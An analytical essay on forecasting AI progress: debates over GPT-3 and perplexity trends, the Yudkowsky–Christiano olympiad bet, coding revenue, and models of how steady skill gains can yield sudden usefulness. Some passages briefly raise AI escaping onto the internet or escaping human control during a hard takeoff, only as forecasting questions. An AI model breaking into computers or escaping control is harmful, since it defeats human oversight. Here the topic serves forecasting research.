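The two sides argued most directly about GPT-3, in the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's discussion in late 2021. Barnett posted a graph of the best perplexity scores on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that researchers had long used to compare language models. GPT-3 was the last drop on the graph, a year or two ahead of the trend, and Barnett called this a discontinuity, but not a shocking one. He suggested that GPT-3 had impressed people because OpenAI was good at marketing. Gwern replied that OpenAI had only posted a paper, without even a tweet, and that many early readers had found the paper disappointing. Barnett then took back the word "marketing".

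Gwern's main objection was that Barnett had answered the wrong question. People cared about GPT-3 because it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training, which researchers call few-shot learning. The perplexity scores had given no sign of this ability. Gwern used bits per character, a closely related measure on which lower is also better, and said it wasn't obvious why a model scoring 0.80 would be useful when one scoring 0.90 was largely useless and one scoring 0.95 was a toy.

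Gwern then imagined questioning a forecaster who had only the line on the graph. At what score could a language model break into computers and escape onto the internet? When would models solve Winograd schemas, sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to? Would few-shot learning arrive with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a billion, or 100 billion? Which ability would come after programming, and what would a model with a trillion or ten trillion parameters be like? Would larger models suddenly improve at abilities that had resisted progress, such as reasoning about causes? How much economic value would the next improvement of 0.01 bring, and how low would the score have to go before a company could sell enough access to pay for it? Had anyone written down predictions about any of this? The imaginary forecaster could predict only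 the score and the cost of the computing.

Barnett replied that his point was about predictability, not that GPT-3 was dull. Gwern asked him to name anyone who had predicted in 2018 how a model with 1.5 billion parameters would behave, or that a model with ten times more parameters would be capable of few-shot learning. Barnett knew of no one, but he thought Gwern was asking for a far more specific prediction than that a model would score about as well as GPT-3.

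Another commenter disagreed that perplexity was so uninformative. Researchers study how it relates to performance on particular tasks, and a Google paper on chatbots had found a highly linear relationship between perplexity and how sensible and specific people judged the replies to be. A forecaster could use that relationship to estimate how well a future model would hold a conversation. This is a good answer to the claim that perplexity predicts nothing people care about. It helps less with Gwern's harder questions, because conversation quality is an average over many replies, and an average can rise steadily while one ability within it appears suddenly. The commenter accepted that arithmetic might be an exception, but expected such exceptions to be rare.

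Another reply compared perplexity with the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Nobody could have used a graph of transistor density to predict when the smartphone would arrive, or when tiny computers would become cheap enough to replace ordinary switches, but anyone who trusted the graph knew that more changes of that size were coming. This is probably the fairest way to read Barnett's line, which a forecaster could use to expect something more impressive within a few years, but not to predict what it would be. Gwern partly agreed, since one reason GPT-3 mattered was that the trend had continued when many people expected it to fail.

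### Straight lines in the wrong variables

Vaniver, another commenter, made a more general version of the objection to Barnett. If GPT-3 was the first language model to succeed commercially, revenue from such models would have stayed at zero for years and then suddenly risen. Perplexity partly explains this, because a model with GPT-2's score probably couldn't have sold as well. But to predict the revenue, a forecaster would need to know beforehand which perplexity score was good enough to sell. Without that threshold, Vaniver said, the forecaster has straight lines "in the wrong variables".

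Trend lines can still help forecasters predict a sudden change if they know what level a trend must reach to cause it. Vaniver gave the example of a graph of Go programs' ratings with a horizontal line at the level of human professionals. The ratings might rise steadily while the number of wins against top players shot up from zero, and a forecaster could predict that jump by extending the ratings trend. Yudkowsky noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had correctly forecast how much computing power a $10 million supercomputer would have around 2010, but that this didn't help to date AGI because nobody knew how much computing power AGI would need.

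Vaniver also argued that people learn the least from the smooth parts of a graph. A graph of the economic value of horses through history would be mostly smooth, but its trend would change when people first domesticated them, when stirrups appeared, when horses reached the Americas and when cars arrived. These changes show what was driving the value. Someone who extended the trend would have been right in nearly every year but would have missed the effect of the car. However, there are only a few such turning points, and they are much easier to identify afterwards, so people can fit many causal stories to them.

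Vaniver's own AI example was computer security. Vaniver expected that language models would probably be able to do significant security analysis of 2020's code before 2050, and that the change would look sudden after years of steady gains on toy problems. Vaniver guessed that Christiano's side would mostly agree, but would think it odd to look at AI's contribution alone when they could measure the productivity of computer security as a whole. AI Impacts' preference for broad measures supports the same approach. Such a measure shows how much difference a new tool has made, and it can stay smooth if the tool at first only replaces others that were nearly as good. But it doesn't predict when the tool will start to work.

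### Objections and replies

Barnett objects that every product has a first dollar of revenue, and he is right. Vaniver accepted this and expected GPT-3's revenue to grow fairly smoothly once it started, but wanted to know when it would start and why. The size of the change also matters. Christiano would not be especially surprised if developers spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits then went from nothing to $1 billion a year, but he would be surprised if someone spent $1 billion and then earned $100 billion a year. A first sale is therefore poor evidence by itself, but a large return on a small investment would count against Christiano's view by his own account. Earnings are an imperfect measure, though, because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, companies competing to sell the same thing may earn much less than it is worth to their customers.

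Barnett also found it a bit suspicious that only things that are hard to measure jump. Edouard Harris, another commenter, replied that arithmetic is easy to measure and had jumped with GPT-3. GPT-3 had about 116 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Harris argued that one such increase can carry a model halfway up the curve for a particular skill. AlphaFold 2 is another measurable case. This reply answers Barnett's suspicion, but if sudden abilities do show up on benchmarks, a forecaster with the right benchmark can catch them. The remaining problem is knowing which benchmark to choose.

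Selection is a harder problem for this view. People notice and retell the uses that surprised them, and seldom mention the ones they expected. Barnett said that anyone who looks for discontinuities afterwards can find quite a few. BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 language tasks from many contributors, shows how selection can affect even careful measurement. In preliminary results from 2021, the average score rose slowly with model size up to about ten billion parameters and then much faster. One commenter suggested that contributors might have preferred tasks that small models failed and larger ones were just starting to manage, which would make the average rise faster even if AI in general were not improving faster. The reply was that the organisers had accepted almost every task. But the contributors had still chosen what to submit, and they seem to have favoured the hardest tasks they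 could think of.

Finally, Barnett asked why GPT-3's abilities should count against people who follow trends, when none of them had predicted that those abilities would *not* appear. Harris answered that a method for predicting abilities from a model's size would be extremely valuable, so if nobody had used trends to make such predictions, it was probably because they couldn't. That is reasonable, though people also leave valuable things undone for other reasons. Harris allowed that OpenAI had in effect bet that larger models would become more capable overall, and had been right. Yudkowsky and Gwern didn't list GPT-3's abilities in advance either, so Barnett's question applies equally to them. The episode is good evidence that in 2020 nobody could use perplexity to predict when particular abilities would appear, but weaker evidence that a much larger surprise is on the way.

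### What someone who holds this view could record now

Forecasts about applications should be narrower than Yudkowsky's was for Codex, which allowed for so many outcomes that none could have given his view much support. Christiano expected Codex's income to climb quickly to some starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere.

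A forecaster who expects surprises can do better by collecting other people's expectations as well as her own. She could ask trend-followers, AI developers and people in the affected trades which uses they expect within two years, with a probability and a likely date for each. A use would count as unexpected only if nobody listed it or everyone gave it less than, say, 5%. She needs the dates because a familiar use can still come years early, as with AlphaFold 2. She should also define "useful". For the surveyors' deeds, it might mean that several firms rely on the system in live disputes without repeating its work by hand.

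Someone else should choose the results. For example, judges who haven't seen the lists could name the 20 most valuable new uses at the end of the two years. Suppose she expects half of them to be missing from every list and a trend-follower expects a tenth to be. If the uses are independent, six missing uses would favour her prediction by about 4 to 1, and four would favour the trend-follower's by about 19 to 1.

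Even a clear win would show only that people are bad at foreseeing uses, which could also be true if AI were improving steadily. To connect the result with a large sudden gain, a researcher has to write down beforehand how many unpredicted uses she would expect with and without such a gain coming. She should also record what each product cost to develop and what it was worth a year after release, to distinguish a cheap system with enormous value from a small convenience that nobody had bothered to predict.

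Gwern's questions could go on the same form. For each use on the list, a trend-follower would name a benchmark and the score at which the use should become practical. If those scores turn out to be about right, forecasters can use benchmark trends to predict when new uses will arrive, and she should give much less weight to the next surprise.

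## The case for counting only forecasts made in advance

People usually interpret a jump or a new application after it has happened, when they can easily fit it to either view. Some forecasters therefore hold that a result favours one theory over another only if the two theories assigned it different probabilities beforehand. If both assigned the surveyors' discovery a 10% chance, its Bayes factor is 1 and it favours neither, however remarkable it is. If nobody wrote down a probability, each side can choose one afterwards and will tend to choose one that supports its own view.

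Counting only forecasts made in advance gives a theory no credit for merely allowing an event. Yudkowsky thought that leaps like AlphaGo's were the kind of thing that happens. To get more credit than Christiano, he would have had to give such a leap a higher probability beforehand than Christiano did, and lose a little credit whenever no leap came.

### Looking for something to bet on

Yudkowsky and Christiano both appealed to this rule. Christiano said he constantly saw results that seemed to support Yudkowsky's view, such as machine learning papers with surprisingly large effects, but that he saw much more evidence against it. He wanted bets because they would correct for his hindsight bias and his poor sense of what Yudkowsky's view predicted. He offered to bet on anything in AI, science or technology.

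Yudkowsky relied on this rule when he argued that somebody can always draw a straight line in hindsight. When he said a trend might hold or break, he was talking only about graphs that extended into the future. So it wasn't enough for Christiano to report that GPT-3 had not surprised him. Yudkowsky gave more credit to Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, for clearly predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3 in advance.

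Yudkowsky and Christiano still found very little to bet on, partly because both forecast the next few years by extending straight trend lines where they can. The events that would most favour Yudkowsky's view would come so close to the end of the world that he would have little chance to collect his winnings. He named some events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view, including someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect that either, at least until people had already faced the main dangers of AI.

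Christiano and Yudkowsky also cared about different quantities. Christiano guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that this would double in a typical year, not grow tenfold. He defined smooth growth as most of the increase, on a logarithmic scale, coming in years when the value less than tripled. Yudkowsky thought the use of machine translation might jump but doubted that anyone could charge much for it, so both predictions could easily come true.

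Another problem was that Yudkowsky spread his probability widely. He said it would be very hard to find an event within five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely. Christiano suggested using several less likely events instead, each of which he might put at 5% and Yudkowsky at 20%. With five independent events, the result would favour Christiano by about 2.4 to 1 if none happened, and Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1 if one did or nearly 10 to 1 if two did. That would have been a useful test, but they settled on only one question.

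Yudkowsky pointed out that Christiano could publish his own forecasts and build a reputation. Christiano replied that if 2 of 20 unlikely events happened, nobody would know what to conclude without a second set of forecasts to compare with his.

### The mathematics olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six very hard problems. About 8% of contestants win gold. In late 2021, Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if AI produced some shocking results in theorem proving in 2023 and then won olympiad gold in 2024. Christiano gave gold in 2024 about a 1% chance and gold by the end of 2025 less than a 4% chance.

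Another commenter mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave about 8% for 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky doubled their figure and said "at least 16%" for the technical ability existing by the end of 2025. He hadn't yet looked at any measure of progress in the field.

Christiano then reviewed the problems from ten past contests. He found that four correct answers out of six were enough for gold more often than he had remembered, and that some years had several problems a machine might solve almost mechanically. An AI would also get four attempts, from 2022 to 2025, and might need only one lucky year. He raised his forecast for gold to 8%. He was more doubtful that AI could solve the hardest problem, and gave that a 4% chance.

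Christiano published the final numbers in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, along with a rule for choosing the hardest problem. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or was algebra in a year when problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In those cases it would be problem 3. Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem. Christiano invited him to go above 16% for gold, since a bolder forecast would earn more credit if it came true and lose more if it didn't, and then treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%.

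In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard. It solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points out of 42, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). Olympiad coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. The model read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the 4.5-hour time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had reached the silver standard with 28 points, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages first, and the computing took two to three days.

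OpenAI had announced its own gold-level result two days before Google. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the programmer Simon Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of 4.5 hours, without tools or the internet. A second post by Willison, also titled *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, adds that the two models got the same score by solving the same problems, 1 to 5. Both failed only on problem 6, which was also the hardest under Christiano's rule.

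Christiano had given an 8% chance to the event that happened and a 4% chance to the one that did not. A public prediction market on the gold medal resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

### What the gold medal is worth as evidence

The Bayes factor for gold is 0.16/0.08, or 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Had there been no gold by the end of 2025, it would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. Christiano called the first result one "bit" of credit for Yudkowsky and the second an eighth of a bit for himself. One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a judge who had trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1.

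Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He would raise his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. These changes correspond to Bayes factors of about 2.3 and 2. Writing them down in advance is a good habit because people can lose a bet without changing their beliefs. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a separate bet with Michael Vassar, who asked for ideas on how winning such bets could get people to update.

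But a fair judge should probably shift their odds by less than a factor of 2. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought a factor of about 1.05 was enough, which would take a judge from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed that 2 was too much to prescribe to others. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while the judge wants to know whose view of AI is right.

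As a rough calculation, suppose the judge thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the two forecasts followed from the two theories. Otherwise they were guesses about a contest, and both theories should have given gold the same probability, say 12%. Averaged over both cases, gold had a 13% chance on Yudkowsky's theory and 11% on Christiano's. The factor is therefore about 1.2, and the judge's probability for Yudkowsky's theory rises from 50% to 54%.

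There is good reason to discount the result this heavily. In Christiano's theory, progress is steady where many people are already spending a lot, and few had spent much on theorem proving. He wrote beforehand that the bet would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields. He also wrote that there was almost no trend to extend, which weakens any later claim that olympiad gold was on trend. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his plan to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and the smaller update seems better supported.

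Other people also beat Yudkowsky's number without sharing his theory. One commenter gave 30%, which scores nearly twice as well as 16% by the same arithmetic. Another believed that most people working in deep learning would have gone above 16%. A trader pushed the new prediction market down from 58% to 40% and still thought the price was too high, but complained that betting against it would mostly tie up money for years. Anyone could have made a good forecast about the olympiad by being optimistic about AI and mathematics, with no opinion on whether AI would suddenly escape human control.

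The failure on problem 6 doesn't affect the official score, because Yudkowsky gave no probability for it. In the 2021 discussion, Christiano gave a gold-winning AI only a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky, who expected AI to leap past the human level, might say 50% or more. If Yudkowsky had accepted 50%, the probability of gold with exactly five problems would have been 0.16 × 0.5, or 8%, on his forecasts and 0.08 × 0.8, or 6.4%, on Christiano's. The factor favoring Yudkowsky would have shrunk from 2 to 1.25. The models' score was well inside the human range, as Christiano expected, although AI was solving open research problems little more than a year later.

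### Revenue from coding tools

Christiano guessed that Codex's revenue would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. This forecast came closer to the real disagreement because it was about economic value, and he and Yudkowsky nearly bet on it. Yudkowsky offered to take "literally anything else", but Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would be above or below some figure, because a big jump in value would surprise him and a flop would not. Yudkowsky then proposed that he win if income looked "jumpier" than a smooth exponential, and asked how to quantify that. They never quantified it, although Christiano's threefold rule for machine translation would have been a reasonable start.

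The guess about the size of the market was much too low. Even starting from a full $10 million in 2021, doubling every year gives only $320 million in 2026. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in September 2026 at around $65 billion. For the guess to hold, coding tools would have to bring in less than 0.5% of that, and no other company could be selling any. Coding is one of Anthropic's main businesses, and if it accounts for even 5% of revenue, the guess was too low by a factor of ten.

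It is harder to tell whether the growth was *smooth*, because a company's total revenue is consistent with more than one path. Going from $10 million in 2021 to 5% of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 takes average growth of a little over threefold a year. Income could have risen at that rate every year, as a steeper version of Christiano's curve, or it could have stayed small for several years and then risen sharply.

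The size of the miss slightly favours Yudkowsky, because his much looser forecast allowed for a leap. But it also allowed for stagnation, and nobody can work out how much credit he should get without knowing how he divided his probability between the two.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

A single bet between two people is a very small sample. In October 2026 Todd scored a larger collection of forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

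Todd's worst miss was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In 2025 he forecast that the best score would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Both forecasts were more optimistic than most.

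His other three formal forecasts look better. In April, AI agents could complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, which most forecasters had expected by the end of 2026. Todd had forecast six hours by then, which still seemed on track. AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most people had expected but within Todd's range. His revenue forecast may even have been too high. OpenAI and Anthropic passed a combined $100 billion a year by July, when superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd's median for the leading companies was $225 billion.

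These errors show that progress was faster than people expected, not that it was sudden. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so by his account a forecaster who had trusted it would have done better, which supports forecasting by extending recent trends. The misses also share a cause, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses.

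Todd's second reason is arithmetical. He had expected a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark to be followed by a rise from 10% to 12%, but on a steady logarithmic curve it would be followed by a rise from 10% to 20%. Such doubling is possible only while scores are low, since a score of 60% can't double, but it explains how a steady trend can beat a forecast by a wide margin.

At least one forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI progress through 2027 in detail, ending with a rapid takeoff to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numbers and found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. That is a good result for people who expect a takeoff, and better than the superforecasters' results. However, it tests only the predictions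 about the lead-up to the takeoff. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff itself would begin in late 2027 at the earliest.

A forecaster can also be badly surprised by a fairly small departure from trend. In January 2026, a researcher now at METR, which measures AI capabilities, predicted the *time horizon* that AI would reach by the end of the year, meaning the length of software task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. The researcher's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) reports that only a month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released two and a half months after the previous leader. The researcher called the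 January forecasts much too conservative and now guessed more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

On the earlier trend, the figure doubled a little less than twice a year. At that rate, going from five hours to 12 should take about eight or nine months, so the new model was roughly half a year ahead. AI Impacts would not count that as even a moderate discontinuity. The measurement was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The author had better grounds for revising the forecast than the single figure of 12. The test set had 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Progress would have had to slow to one doubling in ten months for the year to end at 24 hours. The January forecast is useful because its range was on record, so readers can judge the February revision without relying on anyone's memory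 of what seemed likely.

### Surprises that nobody can name

An obvious objection to counting only advance forecasts is that nobody can describe the most important surprises beforehand, let alone assign them a probability. A forecaster who follows the rule strictly might learn a great deal from benchmark scores and ignore a new ability that mattered far more, because it was on no one's list. Yudkowsky has a related complaint, that the future is hard to predict, and he doesn't think his view of how AI ends up commits him to details of how it gets there.

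But "it could be anything" is also a forecast once someone attaches numbers to it. Suppose the market for a new AI product could develop in five ways. A forecaster who has no idea which will happen gives each of them 20%, while a rival gives 60% to smooth growth and 10% to each of the others. Smooth growth then favours the rival by 3 to 1, and anything else favours the first forecaster by 2 to 1. She can earn credit for saying that the future is unpredictable, as long as she loses credit when the boring outcome happens. Christiano made this complaint about Codex, saying that Yudkowsky ought to be a little surprised each time.

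Forecasters can also predict the number and size of surprises without naming any of them. One commenter on the 2021 discussion expected many cases in which making a model 100 times bigger would improve some ability far more than a straight-line trend would suggest, with a median guess of at least 2 such cases in 2022 and at least 100 by 2030. An uncontrolled takeoff would look like one unusually large case, perhaps bigger than 99% of those before it, that set off others.

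To use such counts as evidence, two forecasters would first agree on what qualifies as a surprise, for example any result at least two years ahead of trend on a fixed list of benchmarks, or any valuable use that nobody had predicted. Suppose one forecaster expects an average of one surprise a year, the other expects three, and the surprises arrive independently. A year with three surprises favours the higher forecast by about 3.7 to 1, and a year with none favours the lower one by about 7.4 to 1. Either result is much stronger evidence than the olympiad bet gave, and neither forecaster has to know what the surprises will be. They should make separate forecasts for larger surprises, such as results ten years ahead of trend, because many small surprises could otherwise hide the absence of big ones.

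This reply works best if the commenter was right that a takeoff would be an extreme case of a familiar kind of event. Forecasters could then use the number and size of ordinary surprises to help estimate how likely a very large one is. But Yudkowsky thinks the decisive system may cross a threshold that no earlier system came near. If so, years of careful counting could produce exactly the results Christiano expects until a system crosses that threshold.

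## Whether steady scores can hide sudden usefulness

Ordinary uses of AI may also have skill thresholds, lower than the decisive one Yudkowsky has in mind. If so, Christiano could be right that AI capabilities improve smoothly, and Gwern could be right that new uses of the same systems arrive without warning. A simple model shows how this could happen and how sudden the new uses would be.

### How small errors multiply

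*Latent ability* is an underlying level of skill that researchers can't observe directly but can infer from many test scores. Suppose that it rises in a straight line, by one unit a year. The chance that a system gets one step of a job right then depends smoothly on its ability. A common choice is the logistic curve,

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a))

where a is latent ability and p is the chance of getting the step right. At an ability of zero, p is 50%. Near the top of the curve, each extra unit of ability removes almost two-thirds of the remaining errors.

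A job with n steps succeeds only if every step is right. If each step has probability p of being right and errors are independent, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ. If reconciling a set of old property deeds takes 100 steps, for example, that probability is p¹⁰⁰.

| Year | Success on one step | Success on the 100-step job |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | practically 0% |
| 2.9 | 95% | 0.6% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 37% |
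| 6.9 | 99.9% | 90% |

In the first three years, the score on single steps nearly doubles, but the system is still no use to the surveyors. Over the next four years, the score rises by less than five percentage points, which could easily look like a benchmark near its maximum score, yet the system goes from almost never finishing the job to finishing it nine times in ten.

Accurate graphs of the same progress can show a huge jump or none, depending on what a researcher plots. If they plot only finished jobs, the success rate rises by 0.6 percentage points in the first 2.9 years and by 36 points in the next 1.7. AI Impacts' formula puts the second result about 177 years ahead of a straight-line trend. A graph of latent ability would show no jump.

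However, the multiplication delays the rise more than it steepens it. The success rate on a single step takes 4.4 years to go from 10% to 90%. The 100-step job takes 3.1 years, and so does a 1,000-step job, though its rise starts about 2.3 years later. Three years is not very sudden, so much of the suddenness has to come from how people use the system.

Suppose checking a finished job costs 40% as much as doing it by hand, and the surveyor must redo every failed job from scratch. The system saves money only once it succeeds more than 40% of the time, which happens in about year 4.7. One year later it succeeds 71% of the time and cuts the cost of the work by 31%. Over that year, its score on single steps rises from 99.1% to 99.7%. The saving grows from zero, as Christiano would expect, but a surveyor who had tried the system a year earlier and given up would probably call the change sudden.

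### Why the line does not give a date

To predict when a job becomes practical, a forecaster who knew this line exactly would still need to know how many steps the job has and how often it must succeed. If users accept a 50% success rate, a 10-step job becomes practical in year 2.6, a 100-step job in year 5.0 and a 1,000-step job in year 7.3. If they require 90%, the 100-step job becomes practical in year 6.9, and if they require 99%, in year 9.2. A forecaster missing either fact could predict the trend correctly and still be wrong by four years or more about when the job becomes practical.

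Real jobs don't divide neatly into equal steps, and systems can sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. Figures in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) allow a rough check on the model. The best systems it covered completed half of software tasks that take people just over two hours, but reached 80% success only on tasks of about 25 minutes. If errors were independent and equally likely at every moment, a system that finished half of two-hour tasks would finish 80% of 39-minute ones. Success therefore falls less steeply as tasks get longer than the model predicts, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Real uses should become practical somewhat more gradually than in the table.

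In the same figures, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, someone who needs 80% reliability waits about 16 months longer for AI to do a given task than someone who needs only 50%. Progress has since sped up, which would shorten the extra wait.

### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers had a version of this argument about language models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They plotted published scores from several families of models against the computing power used in training.

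GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition and subtraction, until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until they reached 68 billion. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, while the largest models, with 70 to 280 billion, did much better.

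Flat scores can be misleading. GPT-3 failed a test of word meanings called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later passed without the architectural change they had proposed. A forecast based on the flat scores or on the developers' explanation would have been wrong.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from the scoring. The paper applies the multiplication above to *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. It assumes that a model's average error per token falls smoothly as the model grows. An exact-match score gives credit only if every token is right, so it stays near zero and then rises sharply. A score that counts the wrong tokens falls roughly in proportion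 to the error rate and shows no jump.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the same GPT-3 answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems with a different metric, and the sudden rise in scores became gradual. It also tested the models on many more questions and found that the small models did better than chance even under exact-match scoring. A short test can easily miss this, since a model with a 0.6% success rate has a 55% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions.

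Schaeffer and colleagues then found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps on BIG-bench appeared under just two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that is either 1 or 0. That count would mean little if nearly every task used those scores, but they also rescored some LaMDA results with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared gap between 100% and the probability a model gives the correct answer. They could also create apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

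This is good evidence that many of the abilities had been improving before anyone noticed. Their usefulness can still jump, because a customer who needs a correct sum gains nothing from four correct digits out of five. For that customer, exact match is the right score and the jump is real. The finer score is valuable as a warning if someone has recorded it.

The scoring also can't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already considered the lack of partial credit and called it "at best an incomplete explanation", since jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only has to choose an answer. For six BIG-bench tasks, they measured *loss* (the logarithm of perplexity) on the correct answers. Loss improved even among small models whose task scores were flat, but Wei and colleagues could not use it to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

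Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, repeated the rescoring on MMLU and a second exam, C-Eval, using versions of models saved at different points in training. Accuracy and two smoother scores, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, all began to improve only once the model's general loss fell below a certain level. This conflicts with the LaMDA result, though the models and tests were different. If the same level holds for new models, a forecaster can use it to predict when they will start improving on these exams, but only after someone has observed an earlier model cross it.

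### Predicting particular tasks from general scores

Developers also want to predict what a large model will do before paying to train it. They usually fit a curve relating loss to task score in small models, then extend it to large ones. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked 46 tasks from an earlier project and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%.

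On some of the other 28 tasks, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. The way models were tested also caused some of the irregularity. Scores on a common-sense quiz followed a clean curve in one project and an up-and-down one in another, which used fewer answer choices, among other differences. The 61% failure rate is therefore evidence that a general score is a poor guide to particular tasks, but it greatly overstates how often abilities appear suddenly.

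A general score works better under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which loss tracked ability closely across model sizes and architectures, as long as the training data stayed the same. It also concludes that carefully chosen scores reduce the irregularity without removing it. A forecaster comparing models from rival companies can't assume they were trained on the same data, and usually won't know what the data were.

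Two 2026 projects improved the forecasts by keeping the detail that an average discards. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 earlier training runs. For a new run, the network received the task scores from the first fifth of training and the model's probabilities for individual words, then predicted the remaining scores. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for standard logistic curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future loss. The curves' errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families of models as on familiar ones.

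Many of these scores barely moved, so an error of two points is less impressive than it sounds. On the ten best-known benchmarks in the set, always guessing a task's average score from the training runs gave errors of only 2.4 to 8.8 points. The new method is clearly more accurate than that, but the test provides little evidence about whether it would predict a jump from 5% to 80%.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring p before pⁿ starts to rise. The researchers measured how well each model predicted, token by token, solutions written by human or AI experts. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict most of the right steps. Ranking 18 models this way gave a correlation of 0.81 with their true order on hard reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for ranking by general loss.

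Patel and colleagues also used early versions of one model to forecast its accuracy after 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss. The comparison covered ten multiple-choice tests from a single training run, and loss gave better forecasts on three of them. They have not tried the method on agentic tasks, which are long jobs that a system carries out by itself.

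Errors of this size matter most on long jobs. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a system will succeed at each step 99% of the time, and the actual rate is 97%. Her two-point error is about as small as those in the best results above, but she would expect the system to finish 37% of 100-step jobs when it would finish only 5%.

### Small abilities that do appear abruptly

In the account so far, every underlying skill improves smoothly. On a rival account, many small skills appear all at once, and only their average improves smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn separate chunks of knowledge or skill, starting with the ones used most often.

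For example, suppose that the share of text requiring the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k². A model that has learned the n most common skills still makes errors wherever the text requires a rarer one, and the shares of those rarer skills add up to an amount roughly proportional to 1/n. Its loss therefore halves when it goes from 100 skills to 200, and again when it reaches 400. The loss curve is smooth even though the model learned each skill in a single step. The thousandth skill removes only about a thousandth of the remaining loss, so if that were the skill the surveyors needed, someone watching only the average loss would not notice when the model learned it.

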